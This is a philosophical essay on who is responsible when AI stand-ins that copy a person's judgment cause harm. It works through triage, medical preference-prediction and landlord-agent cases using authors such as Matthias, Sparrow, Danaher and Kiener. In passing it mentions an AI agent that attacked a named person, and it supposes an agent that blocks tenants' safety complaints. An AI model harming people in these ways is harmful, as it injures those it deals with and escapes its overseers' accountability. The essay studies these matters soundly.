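Blame requires a further step, since a principal may have an excuse. Porter would excuse a principal only if they took reasonable care, considered whether the risk was fair to the people exposed to it, and delegated for a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Fairness depends partly on whether those people share in the benefits and have any power to refuse. Jacinta's purpose may well not have been good enough, since she used the car for convenience and enjoyment.

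Porter accepts that this is demanding but argues that a softer rule would let people use their machines to avoid blame. It still seems too harsh on Jacinta. People who drive themselves to the supermarket also endanger pedestrians for the sake of convenience, and few would blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. Porter replies that delegation creates new kinds of harm that people have less control over. That is a good reason to blame Jacinta only if the car drives less safely than she would.

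In Triage, the principle covers the company, any regulator that approved the system, and the hospital and duty officer who put it to use. It does not cover the medic, who neither handed over the task nor authorised anything. The purpose, treating thirty casualties with two surgeons, is easily good enough to pass Porter's third test. The fairness test is harder to pass if the company never asked whether the medic's habits disadvantaged some patients.

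Porter designed the principle for harms that nobody foresaw, but the makers of a stand-in can often foresee harm more easily than Jacinta's engineers could. Nobody intended the car to fail to detect the child, whereas the company built the triage system to rank patients as the medic would, and it ranked the man that way. A careful review of her past decisions would have shown which kinds of patient she tended to rank low.

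### Whom to copy and which habits to keep

The company could not have chosen the medic simply by looking for someone who gets triage right, because triage often has no right answer, as Hu and colleagues observe. That is why they study decision-makers' tendencies. The choice of tendency can change who gets treated first. Ravichandran and colleagues found that a setting for moral desert moved a thief behind a less badly injured man.

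The way makers describe these settings can hide how much is at stake. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which assesses language models on triage, defines a very fair decision as one that puts need ahead of affiliation or emotional attachment. Its description of low fairness begins more mildly, with criteria that "reflect the unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine. A hospital manager who read only that sentence would be unlikely to realise that the setting meant favouritism.

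The company must decide whether its system should copy the medic's habit of moving her own soldiers up the list. If it keeps the habit and sells the system for use on patients, it has in effect endorsed favouritism. The medic may have had a partial excuse, such as loyalty to people she had served with, and her favouritism affected only the casualties she treated herself. The company has no such loyalty to the casualties, and its system would repeat her favouritism at every hospital that buys it.

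The company also has to decide how the habit applies in a new setting. If none of the injured belong to the medic's unit, the system might favour soldiers over civilians, hospital staff over strangers, or nobody at all. Her record may not show which of these would copy her faithfully. If the company leaves the choice to the model, that is also a decision by the company.

"Endorsed" may be too strong if the company never noticed the habit. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a reckless driver, who knows that her brakes are bad and drives anyway, from a negligent one, who has never had them checked. A company would likewise be reckless if it measured the medic's favouritism and left it in, and negligent if it never checked for it. McVay and colleagues have already scored people on this habit, so a company that sells triage software has little excuse for not checking.

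If the company removes the habit, it can no longer claim to sell the medic's judgment. The man might move from twelfth to fifth, which is better for him, but her experience supports only the ranking she would have made. The new ranking partly reflects the company's opinion of what was wrong with hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this kind of design deference with guardrails, because the system follows a person except where their attitudes are unreasonable. It is near one end of a scale, where the system copies a person as exactly as possible. At the other end, the developer builds a single system and fixes its attitudes for everyone. The closer a design is to that end, the more of the judgment is the developer's own.

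The company is responsible whether it copies the medic's habit or removes it, but removing it and telling the hospital is clearly better, because the casualties gain nothing from an accurate copy of the medic's faults. Decisions about a patient's own treatment are different, because she has to live or die with the result and has a strong interest in the system following her values. A maker who corrected those values would be doing what Millar objects to. Even there, it is hard to avoid having someone decide which of her wishes reflect her deeper values and which are only fears.

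A maker could let the buyer help choose whom to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest offering AI agents the way pension providers offer cautious and adventurous funds, with a record of how each has performed. A company might offer copies of several medics and show how each ranks casualties. A hospital that picked the most cautious one would then have to defend its choice, but the company would still have to explain why it offered a copy of a medic who favours her own unit.

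### Objections from the makers' side

A large company can object that too many people were involved for any of them to be responsible. One person may have collected the medic's records, another trained the model, and a third negotiated the sale. Porter admits that the injured child's mother would take little comfort from hearing that three or more groups of people are responsible. To narrow this down, Porter looks for whoever made the last relevant decision at each level, such as confirming that the system was ready, approving it or putting it to use. This would exclude a computer scientist whose discovery the engineers happened to use. The people who made those last decisions could have a duty to record their reasons and give their names, and some would be more responsible than others.

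This view suits stand-ins fairly well, because a named person can sign a statement that this medic is a suitable model for this hospital. It is less convincing if nobody really chose the medic and the company used her decisions only because they were easy to obtain. But someone still decided to sell the system, and if they never asked whether she was suitable, they are responsible for that omission.

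Makers can also say that they cannot foresee every use. The company might have trained the system for battlefields and not expected a hospital to use it after an explosion in a town. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, a duty of care covers the harms a maker should foresee from a product's likely uses. A food company must guard against food poisoning, and a helmet maker against head injuries. Porter asks makers to answer even for harms they could not have foreseen, but also says that developers must explain a system's limits and users must stay within them. If the hospital ignored a clear warning against civilian use, it would deserve most of the blame. In Triage, however, the company sold the system to the hospital itself, so it can hardly have been surprised that the hospital used it.

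A maker's share of the blame may also depend on who supervises the system after the sale. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison of two crashes in 2016. In one, a Tesla driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, Google's engineers monitored and updated a self-driving car whose passenger had no such role, and Google accepted some responsibility. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps retraining the medic's stand-in after selling it bears more responsibility than one that gives the hospital full control.

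The most serious objection concerns people who want a system to follow their own values. The landlord chose to have the agent copy her, and its developers had no part in deciding how she treats tenants. If they had overruled her on repairs, they might seem paternalistic in the way Millar condemns. Thoma thinks users who really control the settings should bear most of the responsibility for the resulting choices. The case for holding makers responsible is therefore weaker in Correspondence than in Triage.

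Still, the landlord should not be the only one who decides how much danger her tenants face. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the limit. Anyone who builds an agent for landlords can foresee that tenants will write to it about gas leaks and loose rails. Its developers could have made it pass such messages to her while still copying her decisions about paint and parking. If they left out that safeguard to make the product more convenient, the tenant can fairly blame them as well as her, and their failure does not reduce her blame.

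## The view that no one may be fully responsible

The tenant with the broken hip can blame both the landlord and her agent's developers, since either could have prevented the refusal. The family of the man ranked twelfth may have more trouble finding someone to blame, because the medic did nothing that day, the duty officer had no time to question the ranking, and the company supplied the judgment it had advertised. Some philosophers think machines that act on their own will often leave people in the family's position, with a serious wrong and nobody fully responsible for it.

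### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results if the machine does what its manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer is responsible otherwise. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle-maker is to blame if the candle explodes. Matthias thought the rule was fair because an operating manual gives people control over a machine by telling them what it will do. Machines that keep learning after the sale don't fit the rule. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do that, and it cannot learn without making some mistakes.

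Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

Together, the two papers support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

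1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that nobody could predict or control in the particular case.
3. Its makers therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. So do the people who use it or order its use.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
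6. There is no other plausible candidate.
7. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

To support step 3, Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. For step 4, he thinks an officer is responsible for a stray artillery shell but not for a target the weapon really chose for itself. For step 5, he argues that a machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that could move them to sympathy.

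Matthias and Sparrow disagree about what to do. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, so it would have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He thought the least respect owed to an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him and that his relatives can learn who was responsible and why he was killed.

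### What a faithful copy changes

A faithful stand-in does what its manufacturer said it would, so under Matthias's ordinary rule its operator should be responsible. Step 2 also looks much weaker, because a faithful stand-in is easier to predict than an arbitrary learning system. The landlord knows roughly what her agent will write because she knows what she would write. The hospital, however, can predict the ranking only if the company has told it how the medic ranks people.

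Matthias would probably not count a match rate as the right kind of knowledge. He remarks that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so the figure does not help to decide who is responsible. On that reasoning, a landlord who knows that her agent matches her 95% of the time is not responsible for the other 5%, because she cannot tell which letters they will be. This seems to demand too much, since Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy is to blame for driving even though he cannot tell when he will have a seizure.

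Sparrow's version is harder to answer because it does not depend on the system being unreliable. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the commander does not fully control the child, who can make decisions but is too young to bear responsibility for them. Similarly, a stand-in that always decided as the medic would might be very reliable and still unable to bear responsibility for its decisions.

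However, Sparrow also says that an autonomous agent's actions reflect its own ends, while other agents serve ends set by someone else. A stand-in's makers chose whose priorities it would follow, so its ends come from outside. This makes it less like the child and weakens steps 3 and 4. But the priorities belong to the medic, who gave no orders, and the people who did give orders may not share her priorities or even know what they are.

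Each of them can therefore offer an excuse, but some are poor. The medic is fully excused if she never agreed to the copying. The duty officer deferred to the ranking, but deferring is also a decision, so he is excused only if he also had no time to do better. The company says it supplied what the hospital asked for, but the patients didn't ask for the product, so this is no defence if the company never checked whether it was safe for them.

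A real gap in responsibility could arise only if everyone took proper care. Suppose the company tested the system for favouritism and found none, the hospital ran its own trials, and the duty officer had good reason to trust the result. If the ranking was defensible, nobody is to blame for the man's death, since someone had to be twelfth. But nobody would have been to blame if the medic had made the same ranking in person, so using the system has not removed any responsibility that would otherwise have existed.

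Suppose the medic has a habit of ranking patients lower if they speak her language badly, and the stand-in placed the man twelfth because it had picked up this habit, which is too subtle for reasonable tests to find. If she had been at the hospital and done the ranking herself, his family could have blamed her for treating him unfairly, at least if she could have noticed what she was doing. The stand-in's ranking is just as unfair, but nobody who used or built it had the same chance to notice the bias. This is a responsibility gap in the strict sense. Such gaps are probably much rarer than Matthias and Sparrow feared, and they should become rarer as testing improves.

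### Whether a gap is a problem

Daniel Tigard denies that even cases like this contain a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises his argument. If people can trace a harm to someone, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. Matthias had already accepted this about ordinary accidents. When a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay cause a technician on Earth to lose a Mars vehicle in a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

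Tigard is right that a family's anger does not create a culprit. But a ranking that puts a man twelfth because of how he speaks is unfair in a way that a sandstorm is not, and people built, bought and used the system that produced it. His family can reasonably demand an explanation and a correction even if nobody deserves punishment. A European Commission report that Danaher mentions distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to give a public account, pay compensation or prevent the next harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw similar distinctions. Nobody is to blame for the hidden habit, but someone could still give the account, pay the compensation and prevent the next harm.

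Danaher accepts that gaps exist and argues that people should sometimes welcome them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another and neither clearly outweighs the other. His main example is triage, where a doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher thinks that the obligation she fails to meet remains, so she will go on regretting the patient she did not save. In this respect, moral obligations are more like desires than beliefs. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York.

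She could avoid this by getting someone else to choose, but then that person would feel the regret instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher thinks machines could relieve everyone, because they can make the choice without suffering over it. This works only if people also stop looking for a human to hold responsible. If the hospital interrogated the duty officer as though he had ranked the casualties himself, delegating the choice would have spared him little.

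The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows. Two farmers who quarrel over a field may be right to go to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator then decides. He adds that people arguably should not be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, with or without a machine. This second reply weakens his case for machines. If nobody should blame the duty officer for an honest decision between two equally urgent patients, he could make the decision himself, and letting a machine decide would relieve his feelings without changing what he is responsible for.

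Danaher limits his argument to choices that really are tragic and to systems that people have good reason to trust. Triage only partly meets the first condition. Choosing between two patients with equal claims is tragic, but choosing whether to favour the medic's own unit is not, because there is a right answer. Danaher also suggests that designers might sometimes do well to leave the trade-offs obscure, since spelling them out can make a tragic choice harder to bear. That would be bad advice for the makers of a stand-in, because a company that hid how its system weighs patients would also hide the medic's favouritism.

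Danaher acknowledges that companies could abuse the argument. Facebook, for instance, blamed its algorithm's complexity when the public learned that it had facilitated antisemitic advertising. He therefore wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

Another difficulty, which Danaher does not discuss, is that the person a stand-in copies can feel regret even if the stand-in feels nothing. If the medic learned that a copy of her judgment had put a dying man twelfth, she might feel much of the regret that the duty officer was spared. Drawing lots between patients with equal claims would avoid both this and copying anyone's prejudices. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, but not where someone needs to weigh many unequal considerations, as in most of a ranking of thirty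 people.

In Treatment, the daughter may face a tragic choice between her mother's probable wishes and her mother's life. Surrogates often suffer badly after such decisions, so relief would be welcome. If her mother had set up the system and told everyone to follow it, the daughter could truthfully say that the decision was her mother's, so there would be no responsibility gap. If her mother never asked for the system, the daughter chose to rely on its prediction about whether her mother should have the operation. She still has to explain that choice, although her distress is a good reason to be gentle with her.

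### Bearing the weight of a decision

The burden Danaher wants to lift may be something the patient is owed. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that someone facing life in prison or about to lose a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their particular life. She calls this recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply because they are human moral agents.

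Susienka thinks that even an AI system that always agreed with the best doctors could not take responsibility for applying its answer to a particular patient. A doctor who merely reports the answer doesn't take responsibility either. To do that, the doctor has to endorse the decision and accept what it will do to the patient. She believes that professionals also lose something when they stop deciding, because they exercise their own moral judgment less.

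Part of her complaint is that AI judges individuals by statistics about other people. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes. The P4's designers could reply that they want to fit a model to the patient's own record. But as Marchegiani points out, nobody can easily separate what the model learned from the patient and what it learned from everyone else. The complaint about responsibility would remain even if the prediction were perfect, because knowing exactly what the woman in Treatment would have said is different from having a surgeon who decides on that basis not to operate and tells her daughter so.

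Triage fits Susienka's account less naturally, because Susienka concentrates on relationships such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants, and sets apart emergencies in which people have no time to take back control. The duty officer could hardly consider what the ranking meant for each of thirty people. The hospital's managers had more time when they bought the system, but did not know who the casualties would be.

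One objection is that signs of respect depend partly on custom. *Robots and respect*, a later paper by Sparrow, concedes something similar about weapons. If people do the killing and the weapon is only their means, then whether its use disrespects the enemy is essentially a matter of convention. Surgeons and families likewise use a prediction as a means, so if patients came to see consulting one as considerate, doing so would no longer be an insult. Susienka could accept this, provided that someone still made the decision.

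Susienka has a harder time answering a patient who cares mainly about getting the right treatment, and who might prefer an accurate system to a compassionate doctor who often guesses wrong. She proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with its limits settled by public debate. If patients could waive that right, those who preferred the system could say so in advance, and everyone else would still be entitled to a human decision. This seems better than assuming that either Danaher or Susienka knows what every patient wants.

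### Answering without being at fault

Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the driver is still answerable to the child's parents. On his account, a person is strictly answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required.

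Kiener's reasoning builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason remains even when someone fails to act on it. If a father has reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, he has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can no longer do that, so he should do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents, explaining what happened and showing that he takes their child's life seriously. If he dismissed the accident as bad luck, he would wrong them again.

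Shoemaker disagrees, because he ties answerability to judgment and the accident does not reflect any judgment the driver made. Kiener's view has the advantage of explaining why the parents can expect something from the driver that they cannot expect from a witness. It is also milder than strict liability in law, because the driver owes an answer but can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener thinks the usual problem with AI is that too many people are responsible. In one of his examples, an engineer designs a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, and the car's owner fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash,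 since each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and the victims may reasonably approach them first.

Assuming that the ranking contributed to the man's death, the company, the hospital and the duty officer are all strictly answerable for it, because they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against patients dying without timely treatment. This is true even in the version with the hidden habit, where nobody was at fault. The medic also contributed, because the company copied her decisions. But if she never agreed to the copying, she had no duty to guard against what a stranger's product might do in a hospital she had never heard of. If she agreed, she probably had some duty to warn the company about habits she knew of.

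The family would get only limited help from this. Kiener gives them people to question but does not try to give them anyone to blame. Kiener also suggests that when someone was clearly not at fault, a short answer can be enough, such as "I did my best, but I failed". The family might hear that from the company, the hospital and the officer in turn and still not know why the man came twelfth. Sparrow thought relatives were entitled to the reasons for a death. In the case of the hidden habit, people had reasons for using the system, but nobody had a reason for ranking this man so low.

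### Conditions for copying a person

Other proposals set conditions that must be met before a person is copied. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm published one in 2024 for digital duplicates, a category that includes stand-ins. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* describes their five conditions as almost a baseline checklist. The first four are consent, some positive value, transparency and steps to limit harm. The fifth is that the situation does not call for the real person, so a man who sent a copy of himself to listen to his wife every evening would not meet it.

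| Condition | Triage | Treatment | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied person consents | No | Only if she agreed beforehand | Yes |
| The copy does some good | Yes, if it ranks casualties well | Yes, if it helps the family to learn her wishes | Yes, it saves the landlord time |
| People know they are dealing with a copy | The duty officer does; the casualties probably don't | The daughter and doctors do | Only if the agent tells the tenants |
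| Someone limits the risk of harm | Only if the company and hospital test for favouritism | Only if the family can question the prediction | No, since safety complaints never reach her |
| The real person is not needed | Probably | She cannot take part | Doubtful for a dangerous stair rail |

The conditions identify real faults in Triage and Correspondence. But they concern when it is permissible to make and use a copy, and a permissible copy can still hurt someone. Even if the medic had consented and the hospital had tested the system thoroughly, the hidden habit could still have put the man twelfth, and the five conditions would not settle who owed his family an answer. They do make that question easier, because whoever has to limit the risk has a duty to guard against harm, which is half of what Kiener requires for answerability.

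Some later frameworks address responsibility more directly. *Non-death loss and GenAI* sets five conditions for chatbots that simulate a living person as they were before an illness, one of which includes institutional responsibility. The paper also requires consent from the caregiver and from either the person represented or that person's surrogate.

A broader attempt at agreement came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues drafted a framework there, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), and published it in 2026 as *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. The final version has 23 authors, including Nyholm, Earp, Kozlovski and Sweeney. The framework puts harm and proportionality first, supported by four values: permission to use someone's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. It treats duplicates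 as tools for particular contexts, so a value may count for more in medicine than in entertainment. This flexibility probably helped people with different moral views to agree. It also leaves much for others to decide, including who is responsible when a duplicate that satisfied the framework harms someone.

### A named human and the moral crumple zone

Schiavi's proposal in Undark would settle who is responsible before an agent does anything. The agent's owner would define an "authority envelope", which sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. A "human-of-record", who must be a named person rather than a team or company, would authorise the envelope and answer for the agent. This person could pause or disable the agent at any time without their institution penalising them, and anyone affected could trace what the agent did back to this person.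 Scott Shambaugh would then not have had to wait for the owner to come forward to learn whose agent had attacked him.

Like Danaher, Schiavi starts from the regret that hard choices leave behind, which clinical ethicists call moral residue, but he draws the opposite conclusion. An AI agent can produce an apology, but it cannot repair the damage or bear a penalty, so he thinks a person must take responsibility for what remains.

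The proposal fits the landlord's case, since her envelope could require the agent to send her anything about safety. If she left loose stair rails out of that requirement, the tenant would know she had made that choice and could ask her why.

In an institution, the named person may absorb blame that belongs to others. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in automated systems, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher explains that users who had no say in the design take the blame instead of the owners and controllers. Karen Yeung, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, feared that human supervisors would become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". They might be reluctant to overrule the system and still be held at fault when it went wrong. Sparrow saw the same danger in blaming the commanding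 officer, which would give the enemy's relatives someone to hold responsible but would be a grave injustice to the officer.

The duty officer would be a clear example if the hospital named him. He chose neither the system nor the medic, and if he had switched the ranking off, he would have faced thirty casualties without one. Schiavi's rule that the named person answers for an agent even when it exceeds its limits would make his position worse. It would be fairer to name someone who could have refused to buy the system or changed its limits, such as the hospital's medical director. The company should also name whoever approved the medic as a model. On Kiener's view, responsibility does not shrink when people share it, so naming one of them would not reduce the other's responsibility.

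It would also help to read "answerable" in Kiener's sense. The medical director would then owe the family an explanation whatever the system did, but would deserve blame only for her own failures, such as skipping the trials. She would still need enough information from the company to give a proper explanation, and a small hospital with two surgeons may not be able to insist on it. The hospital can name its own director, but has little power to make its supplier name anyone. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias argued that society cannot close the gap without taking on the largest technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

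## Whether a close match makes the decision the person's own

Even if the hospital names its medical director in advance, some people will feel that the ranking was really the medic's, because she would have put the man twelfth too. She gave nobody permission to copy her, so Hobbes's argument from authority can't support that feeling. Anyone who shares it needs an argument that the match alone makes her responsible.

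### The argument from expressed values

Such an argument might run as follows:

1. A faithful stand-in's decision expresses the copied person's values.
2. People are responsible for what expresses their values.
3. Therefore the copied person is responsible for the decision.

The kind of responsibility at issue is attributability. The second premise has serious support. Frankfurt thought a desire is fully a person's own if she endorses it, roughly by wanting to have it and to act on it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, uses this idea to explain why some of a patient's wishes carry more weight than others. Critics, chiefly Watson, objected that the endorsing desire would itself need endorsing, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that at some point the person must decisively commit herself. This answer is already a problem for the argument, because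 a stand-in can copy the effects of the medic's past commitments but cannot commit her to anything new.

The larger problem is that "express" has two meanings. In the stronger sense, a letter expresses the landlord's values if those values led her to write it. In the weaker sense, it only has to say what she would have said, which a stranger's letter could do. Accuracy tests support the first premise only in the weaker sense, but the second premise is plausible only in the stronger sense, because nobody is responsible for a stranger's letter that happens to suit them.

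The medic's influence on the stand-in doesn't make the ranking hers, though a defender can point out that her past decisions shaped the stand-in and so her values are among the causes of the ranking. Suppose she had spent two years training a young medic, who picked up all her habits and ranked the man twelfth. Her influence would explain the ranking, and she might deserve some blame for teaching badly, but the ranking would still be the pupil's. Unlike the pupil, the stand-in is software, and most writers doubt that software can own a decision. The ranking therefore has no obvious owner, but that isn't a reason to assign it to her.

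### Four cases

To test the argument, it helps to vary the match and the permission separately. In each of these cases, someone is badly hurt.

| | The decision matches | The decision does not match |
|---|---|---|
| The copied person authorised it | The landlord's agent refuses to mend the stair rail, as she would have | The agent refuses to mend a boiler that is leaking fumes, though she would have sent someone at once |
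| The copied person did not authorise it | The triage system ranks the man twelfth, as the medic would have | The system ranks a girl twentieth, though the medic would have sent her straight to surgery |

The argument from expressed values and the four views reach these conclusions:

| Case | Expressed values | Person represented | Relying party | Makers | Perhaps no one fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
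| Stair rail | The landlord is responsible | The landlord, who let the agent answer repair requests | The landlord, who let it act unsupervised | The developers share the blame if they built in no safeguard | No gap, since she could foresee such refusals |
| Boiler | The landlord is not responsible | The landlord, for the same reason | The landlord, for trusting an imperfect copy | The developers, who also have to explain the error | A gap only if everyone took proper care |
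| Man ranked twelfth | The medic is responsible | Not the medic | The duty officer and the hospital | The company, for choosing her and selling her judgment | A gap if reasonable tests could not reveal her bias |
| Girl ranked twentieth | The medic is not responsible | Not the medic | The duty officer and the hospital | The company, for selling a poor copy | A gap only if reasonable tests could not reveal the fault |

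Only the argument from expressed values makes responsibility depend entirely on the match. Under it, the medic is responsible for a ranking she never heard of, and the landlord is not responsible in the boiler case, although she put an unsupervised program in charge of her tenants' safety. Both results seem wrong. A defender could soften the second by adding that the landlord is responsible for delegating, but that reason comes from the argument from authority.

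The match still makes a difference for the landlord, since only the refusal to mend the rail fits the way she treats her tenants. Even there, the best evidence of her values is her own decision to hand over repair requests, knowing how she usually answered them. People can therefore learn more from a match about someone who delegated, but the match does not seem able to replace the delegation.

### Predicting a choice and making one

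In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan treats deciding as forming an intention, settling a practical question or making up one's mind. A person can do this without reasoning well. A groom too in love to see his relationship's flaws can still decide to marry, and a patient too confused to weigh her options can still decide to have chemotherapy, though her doctors may not have to follow her decision.

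Even a far more careful prediction is not a decision. If the medic read the casualty notes, she might predict that she would put the man twelfth, then look at him again and put him fifth. Her prediction would have been wrong, but she would not have gone back on a decision. While she is still making up her mind, she can treat the likely answer as a reason to think harder. When the stand-in supplies that answer, the hospital acts on it, so she has no chance to reconsider.

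Enoch examines a similar gap in the ethics of consent. Doctors often justify treating an unconscious patient by saying that she would have agreed. But consent is a power that people have to exercise, so it's puzzling how consent she never gave could justify the treatment.

Enoch's solution is to separate two concerns that are both called autonomy. One is that people should be able to live by their deep commitments. The other, which he calls sovereignty, is that some decisions are theirs to make. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on having salt, but if he insists, she should pass it, because what he puts on his dinner is up to him. Knowing what someone would have agreed to can help others respect her commitments, but it doesn't give her the final say if she never expressed a choice.

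Schwan draws much the same distinction with the example of Hugo, who has recently started a low-carb diet. A colleague fetching his lunch texts to ask whether he wants a salad or a hoagie (a large filled roll), and he asks for the hoagie. Schwan thinks it would normally be wrong to bring him the salad. A stand-in fitted to Hugo's diet plan would probably order the salad, and one fitted to his old receipts might order the hoagie. The second guess would be correct, but Hugo made the choice only when he sent his text.

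Enoch and Schwan discuss how to treat people, not whom to blame, so applying their point to responsibility takes a further step, though it seems a fair one. If predicting that a patient would consent is not the same as her consenting, then predicting that the medic would rank a man twelfth is not the same as the medic ranking him there. In Treatment, an accurate prediction may save the woman from an operation that goes against everything she cared about, which matters a great deal, but the daughter and the doctors still made the decision.

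### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Some critics of preference prediction think even a correct prediction can fail to respect the person. Nathaniel Sharadin first raised this objection against predictors that use data about whole populations. He compared them to statistical sentencing. A judge should consider what makes this offender likely to reoffend, rather than how often people of his race do. Likewise, doctors deciding whether to resuscitate a patient should consider what would lead her to want it, not what people like her tend to want.

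A model fitted to the patient's own record seems to avoid this problem. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin assumes for argument's sake that it does, but he worries that a system optimized only for accuracy can improve its score either by learning people's preferences or by making them easier to predict. He compares it to video platforms, where studies suggest that recommending mild content can lead viewers to prefer more extreme content.

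Nobody can change an unconscious woman's preferences this way, and training a model once on old records doesn't reward it for changing anyone. The worry applies better to people who live alongside their stand-ins. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft a healthy person's advance directive, which she would then edit and approve. If she signs most of the draft because it sounds sensible, the model will predict her stated wishes very well in later tests. A landlord who reads her agent's refusals for years may come to think of refusing as normal. In both cases, the match could be close partly because the person has come to resemble the AI's version of them.

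Starke and Jox raise a different objection in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They argue that even if every technical fault were fixed, a prediction could be correct by chance, so respect must also depend on how someone reaches the decision. It requires understanding the patient's own reasons, which people learn by knowing her and her story. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, so a model that lacks consciousness and free will cannot do so, however often it is right.

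Earp and colleagues reply that it is unclear why understanding a patient's reasons should be a main goal. If a grandfather would not want treatment while in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental capacities, his family would be glad to know this even if nobody could say why he felt that way. He may not have reached the preference by reasoning at all. Relatives who know a patient well often predict the patient's wishes badly, which suggests that they seldom grasp the patient's reasons either. A P4 could also offer reasons for the family to check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like the friend's father after a stroke.

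This reply seems right about how a prediction is useful. The family can look up John's email and ask whether he still felt that way. But in this reply, the prediction is information for other people to use. Neither side of the dispute claims that the patient has made the decision, so neither supports the argument from expressed values.

Patients may also care about how others work out their wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* calls these process preferences and proposes that the P4 predict them too. The woman in Treatment might have wanted her daughter to decide, even if that meant more mistakes. Relying on a correct prediction about surgery would then follow her wish about surgery but go against her wish about who decides. Even if the system also predicted that she would not mind being predicted, it would not have her permission,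 for the reason Enoch gives about consent in general.

### The choice she would make and the choice her values support

Schwan also asked the P4's designers whether it should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues choose the second. For example, a patient may fear needles so much that she would refuse a drug given by drip even when fully competent. They think doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason once she is unconscious, because the refusal would come from her fear and not from anything she values.

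The example comes from Enoch, who compares two patients who need a blood transfusion. One would refuse because he is terrified of needles, the other because she is a Christian Scientist. Both refusals may be equally firm, but he sees his fear as something to overcome, while she sees her faith as part of who she is. Enoch thinks that giving her the blood would be an assault on her very self, whereas if the anxious man passes out, the main obstacle to treating him is gone.

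Enoch admits that some cases are harder. He imagines a devout Christian Scientist who would give in at the last moment and ask for a blood transfusion. If he is conscious and asks, the doctors should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his deep commitment conflicts with his likely choice, and Enoch suspects that both count. The philosopher Daniel Brudney also doubts that the likely choice always deserves the same weight. According to *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* in Bioethics Today, he thinks the weight depends on how unified the patient's values were at one time and over the years, how far she affirmed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them.

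Earp and colleagues' answer makes a P4 harder to test. The usual method compares its predictions with what healthy people say they would choose. If someone says she would refuse a drip because she is afraid of needles, a P4 that correctly discounted the fear would predict that she would accept, and the test would count this as an error. So a P4 that followed people's deeper values might score worse than one that also reflected their fears.

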